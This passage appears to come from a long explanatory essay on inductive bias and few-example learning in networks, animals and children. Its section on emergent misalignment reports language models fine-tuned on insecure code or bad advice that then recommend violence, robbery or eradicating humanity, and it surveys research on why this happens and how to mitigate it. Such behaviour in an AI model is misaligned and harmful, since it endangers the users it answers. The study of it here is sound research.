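The error is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds this ratio. A ratio of 1 gives an error of about 16 per cent, and a ratio of 2 gives about 2 per cent.

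Suppose two clouds are the same size, with no overlap and a signal of 0.5. If D is 12, the formula gives an error of 19 per cent from one example and just under 3 per cent from five. If D is 35, the errors are 7 per cent and about 0.05 per cent. A higher dimension helps because, in a cloud that varies in many directions, the distances between a new photograph and the examples are all close to a typical value. In a cloud with few dimensions, one example can by chance be much nearer or further than the rest.

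More examples reduce every source of error except o_a. If photographs of coatis vary a lot along the direction that separates them from numbats, some will be misclassified even when the average is perfect. More elaborate classifiers can correct for this, but the best alternative the researchers tried did no better than prototypes until it had more than about eight examples.

The size difference makes errors more common in one category than the other. After seeing one example each of two flowers, prairie gentian and plumbago, the classifier recognised 87 per cent of the gentians but only 44 per cent of the plumbagos. It did worse than chance on the plumbagos because their cloud was larger, and a single example does not show how much a category varies.

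Sorscher and colleagues also tested the formula on recordings from macaque monkeys that had looked at pictures of 64 computer-generated objects. They used 168 neurons in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. A prototype classifier using these recordings was right 84 per cent of the time after five examples, compared with 69 per cent for recordings from V4, an earlier stage. On the same pictures, ResNet50 reached 93 per cent and the older network AlexNet 80 per cent. The formula predicted the errors well for both the monkey recordings and the networks.

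The monkey's visual system therefore represents objects in a way that would let one additional neuron learn new categories from few examples. But a computer did the averaging, so the experiment doesn't show that monkeys learn this way. Although the monkeys and the networks reached similar results, the dimension of the clouds changed differently in each. It rose in the networks' early layers and fell in the later ones, whereas in the monkeys it fell until V4 and then rose.

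A category's name can even replace pictures of it. Word vectors are lists of numbers that record which words tend to occur near each other in text. The researchers found a rotation, shift and change of scale that matched the vectors for the 1,000 familiar categories to the network's representations of their photographs. They then used the same transformation to predict how the network would represent photographs of coatis and numbats. This gave 93.4 per cent accuracy without a picture of either animal, slightly more than one photograph of each gave. The learner still drew on a large body of text and on photographs of the 1,000 other categories.

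### Which categories a brain makes easy

A representation that makes some categories easy to learn may make others hard. In *Population codes enable learning from few examples by shaping inductive bias* (2022), Bordelon and Pehlevan calculate how the error of a simple readout falls with the number of examples, for any pattern of neural responses and any task. The readout needs few examples when the task matches the structure of the responses.

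They applied the theory to recordings from the primary visual cortex of mice looking at striped patterns at various angles. The responses favoured categories whose labels change slowly as the stripes rotate. A category such as "closer to vertical than to horizontal" should therefore need fewer examples than one that alternates between yes and no every few degrees. Many other patterns of neural activity would produce the same preference, but they would use more total activity. The recordings came from adult mice, so the preference could come from evolution, from the mouse's own visual experience or from both.

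### In-context learning

With in-context learning, a language model can pick up a new rule without even the small adjustment that a prototype classifier makes. One explanation is that the model works out which of many possible tasks it is facing. If t is a task, D the examples so far and x the new instance, the best prediction is

P(label | x, D) = the sum over all t of P(label | x, t) × P(t | D)

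The second factor comes from Bayes' rule, and the prior for each task is how often it occurred in training. If a network trains on sequences of labelled tennis days, its ideal prior for the rule "warm" is the share of those sequences that follow it. Nobody has to program the Bayesian calculation, because training on next-item prediction rewards the network for approximating it.

Whether a network learns to use the labelled examples in its input depends on its training data. In 2022 Stephanie Chan and colleagues at DeepMind trained transformers on sequences of labelled characters. The networks learned from the examples in their input when items of the same category came in bursts and when there were many rare categories. When there were few categories, spread evenly, the networks tended to store the labels in their weights instead. They could do both when a few categories were common and many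 were rare, as with words in ordinary text.

The variety of training tasks also matters. Allan Raventós and colleagues (2023) trained transformers to predict numbers from examples of linear relationships. Networks trained on only a few relationships behaved as if no others existed, and did badly on new ones. Networks trained on more than a certain number of relationships learned new ones about as well as the standard statistical method for that problem.

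Large language models are trained on far more varied tasks, so their priors are harder to identify. Wang, McCoy and Steinert-Threlkeld (2024), in *Minimization of Boolean Complexity in In-Context Concept Learning*, tested for a preference for simple rules using an invented word, "bnik". Each prompt gave ten positive and ten negative examples. Each example described a situation, such as Alice having 10 of 15 apples, and was labelled yes or no for whether she had bnik of the apples. The model then had to judge a new case.

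The researchers measured a rule's complexity by the number of operations in its shortest description. "Less than 5" needs one operation, and "between 5 and 10" needs three. They discarded any rule that gave almost the same answers as a simpler one, because a model could score well on such a rule without having learned it. Average accuracy fell from 90 per cent on the simplest group of rules to 74 per cent on the most complex for Qwen2-72B, the largest model tested, and from 83 to 66 per cent for the much smaller Gemma 2-9B.

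People also find rules with longer logical descriptions harder to learn. However, text probably mentions "less than 5" more often than complicated conditions, and the models could have learned their preference for shorter rules from that. The study used one style of prompt and only numerical rules, and its models are now old. It is better evidence about which rules are harder than about how accurately current models would learn them.

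### Choosing the training tasks to create a prior

If the training tasks determine the prior, a designer can invent tasks that produce the prior she wants. Prior-fitted networks apply this idea to small tables of data. Noah Hollmann and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2025, described one called TabPFN, which they trained on millions of artificial tables, each generated by a random network of causes and effects. Given a real table, TabPFN takes the labelled rows as input examples and predicts the missing labels. On tables with up to 10,000 rows, it did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of strong conventional methods after four hours of tuning.

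In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023; journal version 2025), McCoy and Griffiths tried to transfer a prior about language to a neural network. The prior came from a Bayesian model that defines artificial languages by combining basic operations and gives higher probability to shorter definitions. They drew 25,000 training episodes from this model, each using one language, and used MAML to find starting weights for a recurrent network. On 56 test languages, the network's scores were similar to those of an earlier Bayesian program that searched for explicit grammars.

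*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors"* (Well, Tarshish and colleagues, 2026) disputes that the network had acquired a prior. A prior weighs against unlikely hypotheses throughout learning, whereas MAML only sets the weights from which learning starts. McCoy and Griffiths stopped training on each test language after 6 to 15 passes through the examples. When Well and colleagues trained the network for longer, it fitted the examples better but new strings worse.

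They also object to the original score, which considered only the 25 most frequent strings. In one test language, each string is some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. After training on ten strings, none with more than four a's, the network correctly predicted where strings would end for up to 51 a's. Beyond that, it predicted the end too early. Even after 100,000 examples, its predictions were correct only up to 45 a's, while the Bayesian program had learned the rule for any number.

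Going from four a's to 51 is still a lot of generalisation from ten examples. The starting weights gave the network an inductive bias in the broad sense, since they affected which hypothesis it reached. But the criticism that this bias differed from the Bayesian model's prior, and depended on stopping training early, is convincing.

### From coloured grids to English

Training tasks can help a model learn language even if they don't look like language. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) began with grids of 12 by 12 cells, each in one of ten states. At every step, a small neural network with random weights determined each cell's next state from the cell and its eight neighbours. Each training sequence used a new random network, so a language model could predict the next grid only by working out that sequence's rule from the earlier grids.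 The researchers discarded the most predictable sequences, which were those that a standard file-compression program could shrink to less than half their size.

Models that trained on 164 million tokens of this material before ordinary text, code or mathematics did better than models that trained without the grids. Their perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next token, was up to 6 per cent lower in the main experiments, and they needed up to 1.6 times fewer tokens to reach a given perplexity. The grids helped more than a first stage of 1.6 billion tokens of natural text. Relatively simple grid patterns helped most with code, and more complex ones helped most with web text and mathematics.

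Most of the benefit came through the attention layers, the parts of a transformer that combine information from different positions in the input. This fits the idea that the models had learned a general method for finding patterns. The gains on reasoning tests varied. With 32 attempts per question, accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6 to 37.9 per cent.

Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, repeated one of these experiments and found that grid training improved the model by 5.4 per cent. They then changed the size of the random starting values in the layer that represents tokens. This change alone improved the model without grid training by 9.0 per cent, and the advantage of the grids disappeared. Lee and colleagues had argued that the benefit was not an artefact of how the models started, because it persisted across model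 sizes and through long training, but they had not tested other starting values.

Stern and colleagues did find that an additional stage of training on grids or nested brackets improved even well-initialised models when only 50 or 100 million tokens of text were available, amounts that researchers have compared with what a person may hear while growing up. With a billion tokens, the additional stage no longer helped. When total computation was fixed, artificial data never gave better language prediction than more training on text, even if that meant repeating the same 100 million tokens.

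This may be partly because the models forgot the artificial tasks as soon as training on text began. Mixing a small share of artificial data into the text throughout training prevented this, but did not clearly improve the models' predictions of language. These results support the idea that artificial tasks can supply a useful but weak bias for learning language, which a moderate amount of real text can replace. Lee and colleagues' largest models had 3 billion parameters and Stern and colleagues' had fewer than 1 billion, so the dispute about larger models is not fully settled.

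### The ARC puzzles

The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), which François Chollet introduced in 2019, is the best-known test of learning a rule from few examples. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change, and the solver must apply the same change to a new grid. The change might be filling in enclosed shapes in one puzzle and completing a symmetrical pattern in the next. Remembering earlier answers helps little because every puzzle has its own rule.

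Language models did badly on these puzzles for years. In December 2024 a version of OpenAI's o3 solved 87.5 per cent of a held-out set, but it used a very large amount of computing and had been trained on many of the public puzzles. The models of the time scored only a few per cent on a harder second version, released in March 2025. By February 2026 Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think had reached about 85 per cent on that version too.

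Some of the difficulty may have come from how the puzzles were presented. A language model usually receives a grid as a string of numbers, row by row, so two cells that touch vertically are far apart in its input. In *ARC Is a Vision Problem!* (2025), Keya Hu and colleagues treated the puzzles as pictures instead. They trained a fairly small image network from scratch on only ARC puzzles and variations of them, then trained it further on each test puzzle's examples. A combination of such networks solved 60.4 per cent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC.

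That network knew no language and had read no web text, so a suitable representation of space provides a good part of what the first version of ARC requires. The network still scored well below o3, and its designers had to train it on extra puzzles made by rotating, recolouring and otherwise altering existing ones. A low score on ARC can therefore result from the wrong bias about grids as well as from a poor general ability to learn rules.

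### Paying for examples in advance

All these learners need few examples of a new category, but only after training on many more earlier examples. ResNet50 could tell coatis from numbats after five photographs of each, but it had already trained on about 1.3 million labelled photographs of other things. TabPFN needs no training on a new table because it has already trained on millions of artificial ones. The earlier examples are worth using if many later tasks can share them, as in Baxter's calculation. They may also be much easier to get than new ones. A computer can generate as many grids or tables as needed, whereas a hospital may have only ten patients with a rare disease.

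How far earlier data reduces the number of examples needed depends on how closely the new task resembles the earlier ones. After five examples, AlexNet was right 94 per cent of the time on new categories from the same collection of photographs as its training data, and 80 per cent of the time on the grey, computer-generated objects that the monkeys saw. Some of those objects may be harder to tell apart, so the change in style may not explain the whole difference. Raventós's networks provide clearer evidence because the experimenters controlled every task. The networks trained on too few relationships continued to treat new relationships as if they were ones from training, even though the examples they were given showed otherwise.

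## Tests in which the examples fit more than one rule

Researchers can identify a learner's bias, even one that nobody designed, by training the learner on examples that fit two rules equally well and then testing it on cases where the rules give different answers. Because the examples don't favour either rule, the learner's answers show which one it is biased towards.

### Red squares and blue circles

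Suppose a learner sees 1,000 red squares labelled "dax" and 1,000 blue circles labelled "not a dax". "Red things are daxes" and "squares are daxes" both fit all 2,000 examples, and would fit another million of the same two kinds. The learner then has to classify a red circle and a blue square. It has learned the colour rule if it calls only the red circle a dax, and the shape rule if it calls only the blue square a dax. It could also call both daxes, as if either property were enough, or neither, as if a dax needed both.

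Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) ran tests of this kind on neural networks in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* Three colours and three shapes make nine combinations, but they trained the networks on only three, one for each label. They then tested the networks on all nine and scored the answers twice, once by colour and once by shape. A network that goes entirely by colour scores 100 per cent by colour and 33.3 per cent by shape, because the two rules agree only on the three combinations from training.

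When colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the label perfectly, a plain feed-forward network and a vision transformer scored nearly 100 per cent for colour and about 33 per cent for each of the other cues. A convolutional network also relied most on colour but made some use of the others. The ranking hardly changed over ten runs with different starting weights. When colour was not one of the predictive cues, the networks relied most on size. On photographs of faces, they relied on ethnicity more than gender, and on gender more than age. A classifier trained on unbalanced photographs could therefore sort people by ethnicity even if another attribute explained the examples equally well.

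### Why the easier cue wins

Shah and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, made one cue much simpler than the other. Each image joined a handwritten digit to a small photograph. In one category a 0 always appeared with a car, and in the other a 1 always appeared with a truck. The networks used only the digit, and swapping the photograph did not change their answers. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that this did not change with larger networks, regularisation, training on deliberately misleading images or combining several networks.

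In another of these experiments, one simple feature and 249 complex ones each predicted the label perfectly. The network did no better than guessing when Shah and colleagues shuffled the simple feature's values among the examples, but its performance stayed perfect when they shuffled the values of all 249 complex features instead.

Which cue a network relies on depends partly on its design. Teney and colleagues used similar collages with ten categories, and standard networks scored no better than chance when only the photograph was informative. Changing only the activation function made the networks rely more on the photograph, but with long enough training they went back to relying mainly on the digit.

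Scimeca and colleagues attribute the preference to networks' general bias towards simple functions. *Feature selection of neural networks is skewed towards the less abstract cue* (2019) suggests that learning speed matters. The networks it tested needed far more passes through the data to learn an abstract cue than a low-level one, so training would reach the low-level solution first.

A learner may still switch to the harder cue if the easy one sometimes fails. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, predict when this happens by giving each rule a total cost in bits:

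total cost = length of the rule + N × extra bits per label

The learner picks the rule with the lowest total number of bits, which is the length of the rule's description plus N times its extra bits per label. N is the number of examples, and the extra bits measure how much worse the rule predicts labels than the best possible rule. Suppose a colour rule takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.5 extra bits per label, while a shape rule takes 1,100 bits and needs only 0.1. The shape rule is 1,000 bits longer but saves 0.4 bits per example, so it has the lower total after 2,500 examples. If colour and shape are perfectly correlated, the shape rule saves nothing, and no amount of data will make the learner switch.

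Marty and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to classify coloured digits as smaller or greater than 5. The colour was an easy but unreliable clue. Each image also carried a small watermark that was highly predictive but useful only to a network that had memorised many patterns. As the training set grew, the networks switched cues as the theory predicted. More data can therefore help at first, by making the digit's shape worth learning, and later do harm, by making it worth memorising watermarks that are useless on new images.

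### Shape against texture

ImageNet's photographs also fit more than one rule, because cats usually have both the shape and the fur of a cat. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested a network that could use only patches of 9 by 9 pixels, too small to show an animal's outline. Its top five guesses still included the right category for 70 per cent of the photographs.

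The researchers separated the two cues by making 1,280 images that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. People and networks chose among 16 categories. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape 95.9 per cent of the time. For four convolutional networks, the figures were 22.1 per cent (ResNet-50), 17.2 per cent (VGG-16), 31.2 per cent (GoogLeNet) and 42.9 per cent (AlexNet). People's preference fits the shape bias that toddlers show when they learn names.

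Later work found problems with the images. They had texture in the background as well as on the object, and *Signal Strength and Noise Drive Feature Preference in CNN Image Classifiers* (2022) found that ResNet-50's preference for texture rose steadily as the background texture became stronger. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, add that the supposed texture included colours and pieces of outline. They also point out that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

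Burgert and colleagues therefore removed one cue at a time instead of setting two against each other. They smoothed away texture, or cut each image into a grid and shuffled the pieces. An older ResNet-50 kept 80 per cent of its accuracy without texture and 83 per cent with nine shuffled pieces, but only 28 per cent with 36. People kept 76 per cent of theirs with 36 pieces. The older network apparently depended more on small pieces of outline than on texture or overall shape. People needed an intact shape much less than their 95.9 per cent in the conflict test would suggest. The two tests measure different things, since a learner may prefer one cue when two conflict and still do well without it.

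Newer models behave more like people. The same ResNet-50 design, trained with a modern method, kept 62 per cent of its accuracy with 36 pieces, and ConvNeXtV2, a newer convolutional network, kept 65 per cent. Models trained on images together with text matched people most closely. In the same study, the features that models relied on also varied with the type of image. Models for medical images relied most on colour, and those for satellite and aerial images relied more on texture than those for ordinary photographs.

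### Equal scores, different rules

Scimeca's networks nearly always relied on the same cue. In other cases, which rule a network learns depends on chance. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet, varying only the random seed, which sets the starting weights and other random choices. They also made 30 copies of BiT, a larger network pretrained on about 300 million photographs, varying only random details of the final training.

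The copies of each network did equally well on ordinary test photographs. The researchers then tried them on heavily pixelated versions of these photographs and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of everyday objects in varied positions and settings. The table gives average percentages.

| Measure | ResNet-50 | BiT |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on ordinary photographs | 75.9 | 86.2 |
| Accuracy on pixelated photographs | 19.7 | 55.5 |
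| Accuracy on ObjectNet | 25.9 | 52.0 |
| Two copies disagree, ordinary photographs | 16.0 | 6.4 |
| Two copies disagree, ObjectNet | 50.9 | 25.3 |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 copies had a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points on ordinary photographs and 2.4 on pixelated ones. A copy's accuracy on ordinary photographs barely predicted its accuracy on pixelated ones. D'Amour and colleagues call the cause *underspecification*, which means that training could produce many classifiers with equally good test scores, and nothing in the procedure selects the one that will work on other kinds of data. The tennis learner whose examples all come from summer has the same problem, because "sunny" and "sunny and warm" fit those examples equally well.

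The researchers found similar variation in a system for detecting diabetic eye disease. Ten versions scored nearly the same on the standard test, but their scores differed more on images from a type of camera that was not in the training data. A hospital with that type of camera could not have used the standard test scores to choose the best version.

### From insecure code to general malice

Fine-tuning a language model, which means training it further on examples of one task, can create the same ambiguity. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for computer code, each paired with an answer containing a security flaw. These examples fit both a narrow rule, "write insecure code", and a much broader one, "act maliciously".

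The fine-tuned model often followed the broader rule. On questions unrelated to programming, some of its answers recommended violence as a quick way to make money or called for the eradication of humanity. Betley's team named this *emergent misalignment*. Models trained on secure code did not show it, so fine-tuning on code was not enough to cause it. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports that the rate of misaligned answers was 20 per cent on eight questions that Betley's team picked afterwards for their interesting results, and 6 per cent on 48 questions that the team had fixed in advance.

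Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the finding at OpenAI and extended it to bad advice on eight subjects, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. For each subject they wrote 6,000 questions with correct, subtly wrong and obviously wrong answers. Models trained on either kind of wrong answer became broadly misaligned, but models trained on the correct answers did not. When someone needed money, one model trained on bad car advice suggested robbing a bank.

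The effect varies greatly between models. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and secure code and compared how they completed 240 sentences. Given "If someone betrayed me after I trusted them, I would", DeepSeek-V3.1 wrote "end the friendship" after training on secure code, but described threatening the person with a gun after training on insecure code. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which both have more than 200 billion parameters, showed a significant difference in both training runs. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that alignment scores fell after training on insecure code in all four large models it tested, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5.

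*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested eight open models trained on 13 narrow data sets for eight kinds of bad behaviour, using 3,202 test items and excluding items on the same subject as the training data. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. It was near zero for models trained on good answers to the same prompts. Ministral's figure may partly reflect a loss of ability, since the model also did worse on tests of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3.8's may be low because the fine-tuning method left much of that model's unusual architecture unchanged. Model size made no clear difference, but the largest model had only 70 billion parameters.

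### Why the broad rule is easier to reach

A model trained on examples of bad medical advice could learn the rule "give bad medical advice and otherwise behave normally", which would fit the examples just as well as general malice. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) cite a finding by Anna Soligo and colleagues that the general solution is much easier to reach than the narrow one, on measures of efficiency and stability. Zhang's team also looked for a narrower solution by training a model on risky financial advice with many schedules for the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the weights. No schedule produced a model that behaved clearly better on other subjects while doing equally well on the training examples.

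To explain this, Wang and colleagues broke down GPT-4o's internal activity into 2.1 million features and found one, which they call a "toxic persona", that was active in all their misaligned models. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They also produced broad misalignment through reinforcement learning, which gave the model a score for each answer but no bad answers to copy. They conclude that such a simple signal probably activates something already in the model. If so, this would be another case of a network learning the simpler of two rules, because general malice may only require strengthening one existing feature, while malice confined to medicine needs an extra condition.

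Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, disagree that the model takes on a new persona. They measured how close 822 test prompts were to the fine-tuning examples in the original model's internal representation. The further away a prompt was, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation across 12 combinations of model and data was −0.73, compared with only −0.07 before fine-tuning. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, with the same content reduced misalignment by 52.5 per cent on average. The learned rule therefore seems to be broad but not universal, and to weaken with distance from the examples. Fine-tuning could still be strengthening an existing feature, but more for some prompts than for others.

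Schreiber and Goldstein found that models had learned most of the coding task before misalignment appeared. If the broad rule were the first one that training reaches, the two should have appeared together. Training may pass through a narrow solution and later settle on a more stable, broad one, but nobody has shown this. Domingues and colleagues consider the question open, because the explanations rest on different data, models and training methods.

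### Rules that the test leaves out

An ambiguous test compares only the rules its designer thought of. A network that classifies a red circle as a dax could be responding to the colour of the object, the total amount of red in the picture or the colour of one pixel in the middle. In Scimeca's experiment with faces, the networks scored perfectly on combinations like those in training. Ethnicity, gender and age together could not explain those scores, so the networks were probably also using a cue that nobody had labelled.

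The choice of questions can also hide a change in behaviour. Domingues and colleagues found that models trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers on average to Betley's eight original questions, but became noticeably more discriminatory on other tests. A researcher who used only the eight questions might have concluded that the models had learned just the narrow rule.

Tests that use familiar categories are also harder to interpret, because the learner already knows something about cats and elephants. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (2022) contrasts Geirhos's 16 everyday categories with the new objects that psychologists use to test children. When a network calls a cat with elephant skin an elephant, its answer reflects what it learned about those animals from ImageNet. The same network might still use shape to learn the name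 of a new object.

### Breaking the correlation

The most direct remedy is to add examples on which the rules disagree. One correctly labelled red circle rules out either "red" or "square". Networks need more such examples, but the method works for them too. Geirhos and colleagues repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a random painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's share of shape answers from 22 to 81 per cent. Its accuracy on ordinary photographs fell from 76.1 to 60.2 per cent, but training on both kinds of image and then briefly on ordinary ones raised it to 76.7 per cent.

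The labels on the new examples determine which rule a model learns. *Shape-Texture Debiased Neural Network Training* (2020) describes images that combine a chimpanzee's shape with a lemon's texture. Labelling them "chimpanzee" trains a network to use shape, and labelling them "lemon" trains it to use texture. Someone therefore has to notice the ambiguity and know which cue is right.

Adding harmless examples is less reliable if they don't distinguish between the rules. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained models on a mix of insecure code and ordinary good answers. The models looked aligned on standard questions but not in contexts that resembled the insecure code. The mixture ruled out the rule "always act maliciously" but not "act maliciously when the subject is code".

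Retraining afterwards has also given mixed results. Wang and colleagues found that 200 good examples fully suppressed the misalignment that insecure code had caused. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) first reported similarly quick recoveries, but attributed them largely to a difference in length between the good and bad answers. Stopping training early looks more promising. Schreiber and Goldstein saw misalignment in seven training runs. They could stop these runs before it became statistically detectable and keep 93 per cent of task performance on average, although in one case only 75 per cent.

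### Keeping several rules, asking and abstaining

A learner can also keep several rules, as the tennis learner did when it labelled a day only if all its surviving rules agreed. When the rules "red" and "square" give different answers for a red circle, the learner can ask a person or abstain. In a test with three colours and three shapes, a learner that answers only when both rules agree would classify three of the nine combinations and decline the other six.

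This works only if the learner's rules differ enough. Training several networks on Shah's collages would not help, because all of them would use the digit and give the same label to a 0 next to a truck. Teney and colleagues produced networks that favoured different halves of the collage, but they chose the activation functions using extra examples in which only one half was informative. Anyone with such examples could also add them to the training data.

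The disagreement rates that D'Amour and colleagues measured give an idea of how often ordinary networks would ask or abstain. If two copies of ResNet-50 referred a photograph to a person whenever they disagreed, they would refer about 16 per cent of ordinary photographs and 51 per cent of those in ObjectNet. The rise is useful because it is a sign that the images have changed. But the copies still agree on 49 per cent of ObjectNet, and each is right on only about 26 per cent of it, so at least 47 per cent of the answers they agree on must be wrong. For two copies of BiT, the figure is at least 30 per cent.

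## Comparing the data used by children and by deployed AI models

In most of the machine experiments so far, a researcher chose what the learner saw. Nobody controls a child's experience that way, and companies choose training data for commercial AI models to make good products, not to allow fair comparisons. Even so, models use so much more data than people that some researchers think current AI lacks a basic principle of learning. Others think most of the gap comes from unequal starting points.

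### How many words

Patel's June 2026 essay, *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 15 waking hours a day, that makes 197 million words by age 18. Recordings suggest a similar total. *The Richness of Experience* (Raviv, Tsyhanov and colleagues, 2026) found that one American girl had about 10 million words a year spoken around her, which would come to 180 million in 18 years.

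| Learner | Amount of language |
|---|---|
| Toddler starting to form sentences | 10–30 million words |
| Child of about 12 | up to 100 million words |
| Adult of 18 | about 200 million words |
| Llama 3.1 (2024) | 15 trillion tokens |
| Qwen 3 (2025) | 36 trillion tokens |
| Llama 4 Scout (2025) | 40 trillion tokens |

Tokens are on average slightly shorter than words, but the difference matters little at this scale. Llama 4 Scout trained on about 200,000 times as much language as an adult has encountered. Patel calls the gap close to a millionfold, but even 100 trillion tokens, near the top of his range, would be 500,000 times the adult total. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) estimated the gap at roughly 10,000 to 100,000 times, and *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) puts it at roughly 1,000 to 10,000. The estimates differ partly because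 training sets have grown and partly because children of different ages have heard different amounts.

### How many miles

A learner driver who practises for 20 to 30 hours at an average of 30 miles an hour covers 600 to 900 miles. Waymo's driverless cars have covered about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's customers have covered about 10 billion miles using its supervised self-driving software.

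Patel says the gap is still three to four orders of magnitude if we count the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience. That is right for Tesla but too high for Waymo's road mileage. Sixteen years contain about 88,000 waking hours. At 30 miles an hour, Tesla's mileage amounts to 333 million hours of driving, or 3,800 times the teenager's waking hours, and Waymo's amounts to 6.7 million hours, or 76 times. Waymo also trains on billions of simulated miles, which would raise its ratio to the high hundreds or more.

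These totals are the distances the cars have driven, not the minimum they needed to learn to drive. The companies also want their cars to be much safer than a new teenage driver, and rare accidents take many miles to observe.

### The August 2026 reports and a study of eight children

Several news stories in August 2026 said that babies learn language far better than AI. *Even Babies Are Still Way Better at Learning Than AI Models* (Wilkins, 2026) summarised interviews that *MIT Technology Review* had published the day before, and reported no new experiment. Its main figures came from Frank, who said that toddlers produce sentences after hearing 10 to 30 million words, whereas GPT-2 trained on 30 million words generates nonsense.

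The study by Raviv and colleagues, published in *Science* in November, is much closer to a controlled comparison. The researchers recorded family life in 15 American homes for 12 to 14 hours a day over roughly the first thousand days of a child's life. For each of eight children, they trained a separate network from random weights on the speech around that child, in the order it occurred. One part of the network divided the sound into 20-millisecond units, and another learned to predict the next unit. Every week, they tested each network on the following week's speech.

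The network for a girl referred to as Coral learned to distinguish 38 of 39 English speech sounds in about 15 months. Over 24 months it also learned nearly all of a standard list of 649 early words, at about the same pace as Coral. When trained on only 30 per cent of each day's speech, it learned 80 of these words, and when trained on 10 per cent, it learned none. Across the eight children, the networks reached vocabulary milestones an average of 22 days earlier or later than the children did.

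At the end of each simulated day, the network was trained again on earlier speech, mostly from recent days. It needed about 25 to 30 passes in total to learn well, so Coral's 20 million words in two years became at least 500 million words of training. Whether the network used data as efficiently as Coral depends on whether we count those repetitions and on how much a child's brain repeats speech during sleep, which nobody has measured.

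"Learning" a word also meant something different for the network. A word counted as learned once the network had confidently predicted its sounds 15 times, but the network did not learn what any word referred to. The researchers replaced the noisy recordings with clean synthetic speech and adjusted the learning rate, the amount of replay and the frequency of updates to match each child. Antipov (2026), in *ИИ прожил два года как ребёнок и не выучил ни слова*, a Russian news report on the study, notes that with identical settings the networks learned at almost the same pace, although the children did not. The close match in timing therefore partly results from the fitting. The study does show that a network can learn English sounds and word forms from about as much speech as one child hears, without trillions of words or any built-in knowledge of English.

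In an earlier experiment on word meaning, reported by Scientific American, researchers in 2024 trained a model on 61 hours of video and transcribed speech from a camera that a boy named Sam wore at times between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The model learned to match some nouns to pictures. A two-year-old can do much more with words, but the model was trained on only a small part of what Sam saw and heard.

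### Training on a child's share of text

The BabyLM challenge, an annual competition that began in 2023, tests how much a model can learn from a child-sized amount of text. Entrants train models on at most 100 million words in the Strict track or 10 million in the Strict-Small track. The text includes speech to children, conversations, children's stories and film subtitles. Since 2025 the organisers have also limited repetition, so a model may process at most ten times its word limit in total.

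*Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge* (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025) reports on 32 models. Some models trained on 100 million words did about as well as a Llama model with 70 billion parameters on BLiMP, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair that differs in a point of grammar. On a set of language-understanding tasks, however, all the models fell short of both Llama and people. A separate study at the same workshop found that models trained on 100 million words were far behind children at recognising when a speaker breaks the unwritten rules of conversation.

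Frank's "nonsense generator" is therefore too harsh a description of the best small models' grammar, but a fair warning about their other abilities. Small models also lack robust in-context learning, the ability that makes large models look efficient. The organisers considered testing the entrants with prompts alone, without further training on each task, but concluded that models cannot develop this ability from so little data. They cite earlier work in which the internal mechanism for in-context learning appeared only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens. If that holds generally, standard models need a large amount of training data before they can learn a new category from a few examples.

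New training objectives and architectures helped more than the most popular approach, presenting easy text first. Even so, when the organisers retrained the 2024 winning design under the new rules, it scored 63.0 on the language tasks in the Strict track, ahead of the best new entry at 58.4. In Strict-Small, the best new entry won by 58.3 to 57.3. The only new entry that used images did worse than the organisers' older models. In another track, the winning model learned from scores that a Llama model gave its stories. Llama had trained on trillions of tokens, so the winning model's success depended on more data than its own 100 million words.

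The fourth edition, in 2026, keeps the same two limits for English and, according to BabyLM (2026), adds a multilingual track for English, Dutch and Chinese. *Right Tool, Right Job* (2026) reports that on 6 May the best English grammar score in that track was 80.75 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A separate Chinese competition attracted 18 teams, and *The First ChineseBabyLM Challenge* (2026) reports a best score of 60.99 on its language-understanding tasks.

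### The case for a missing principle

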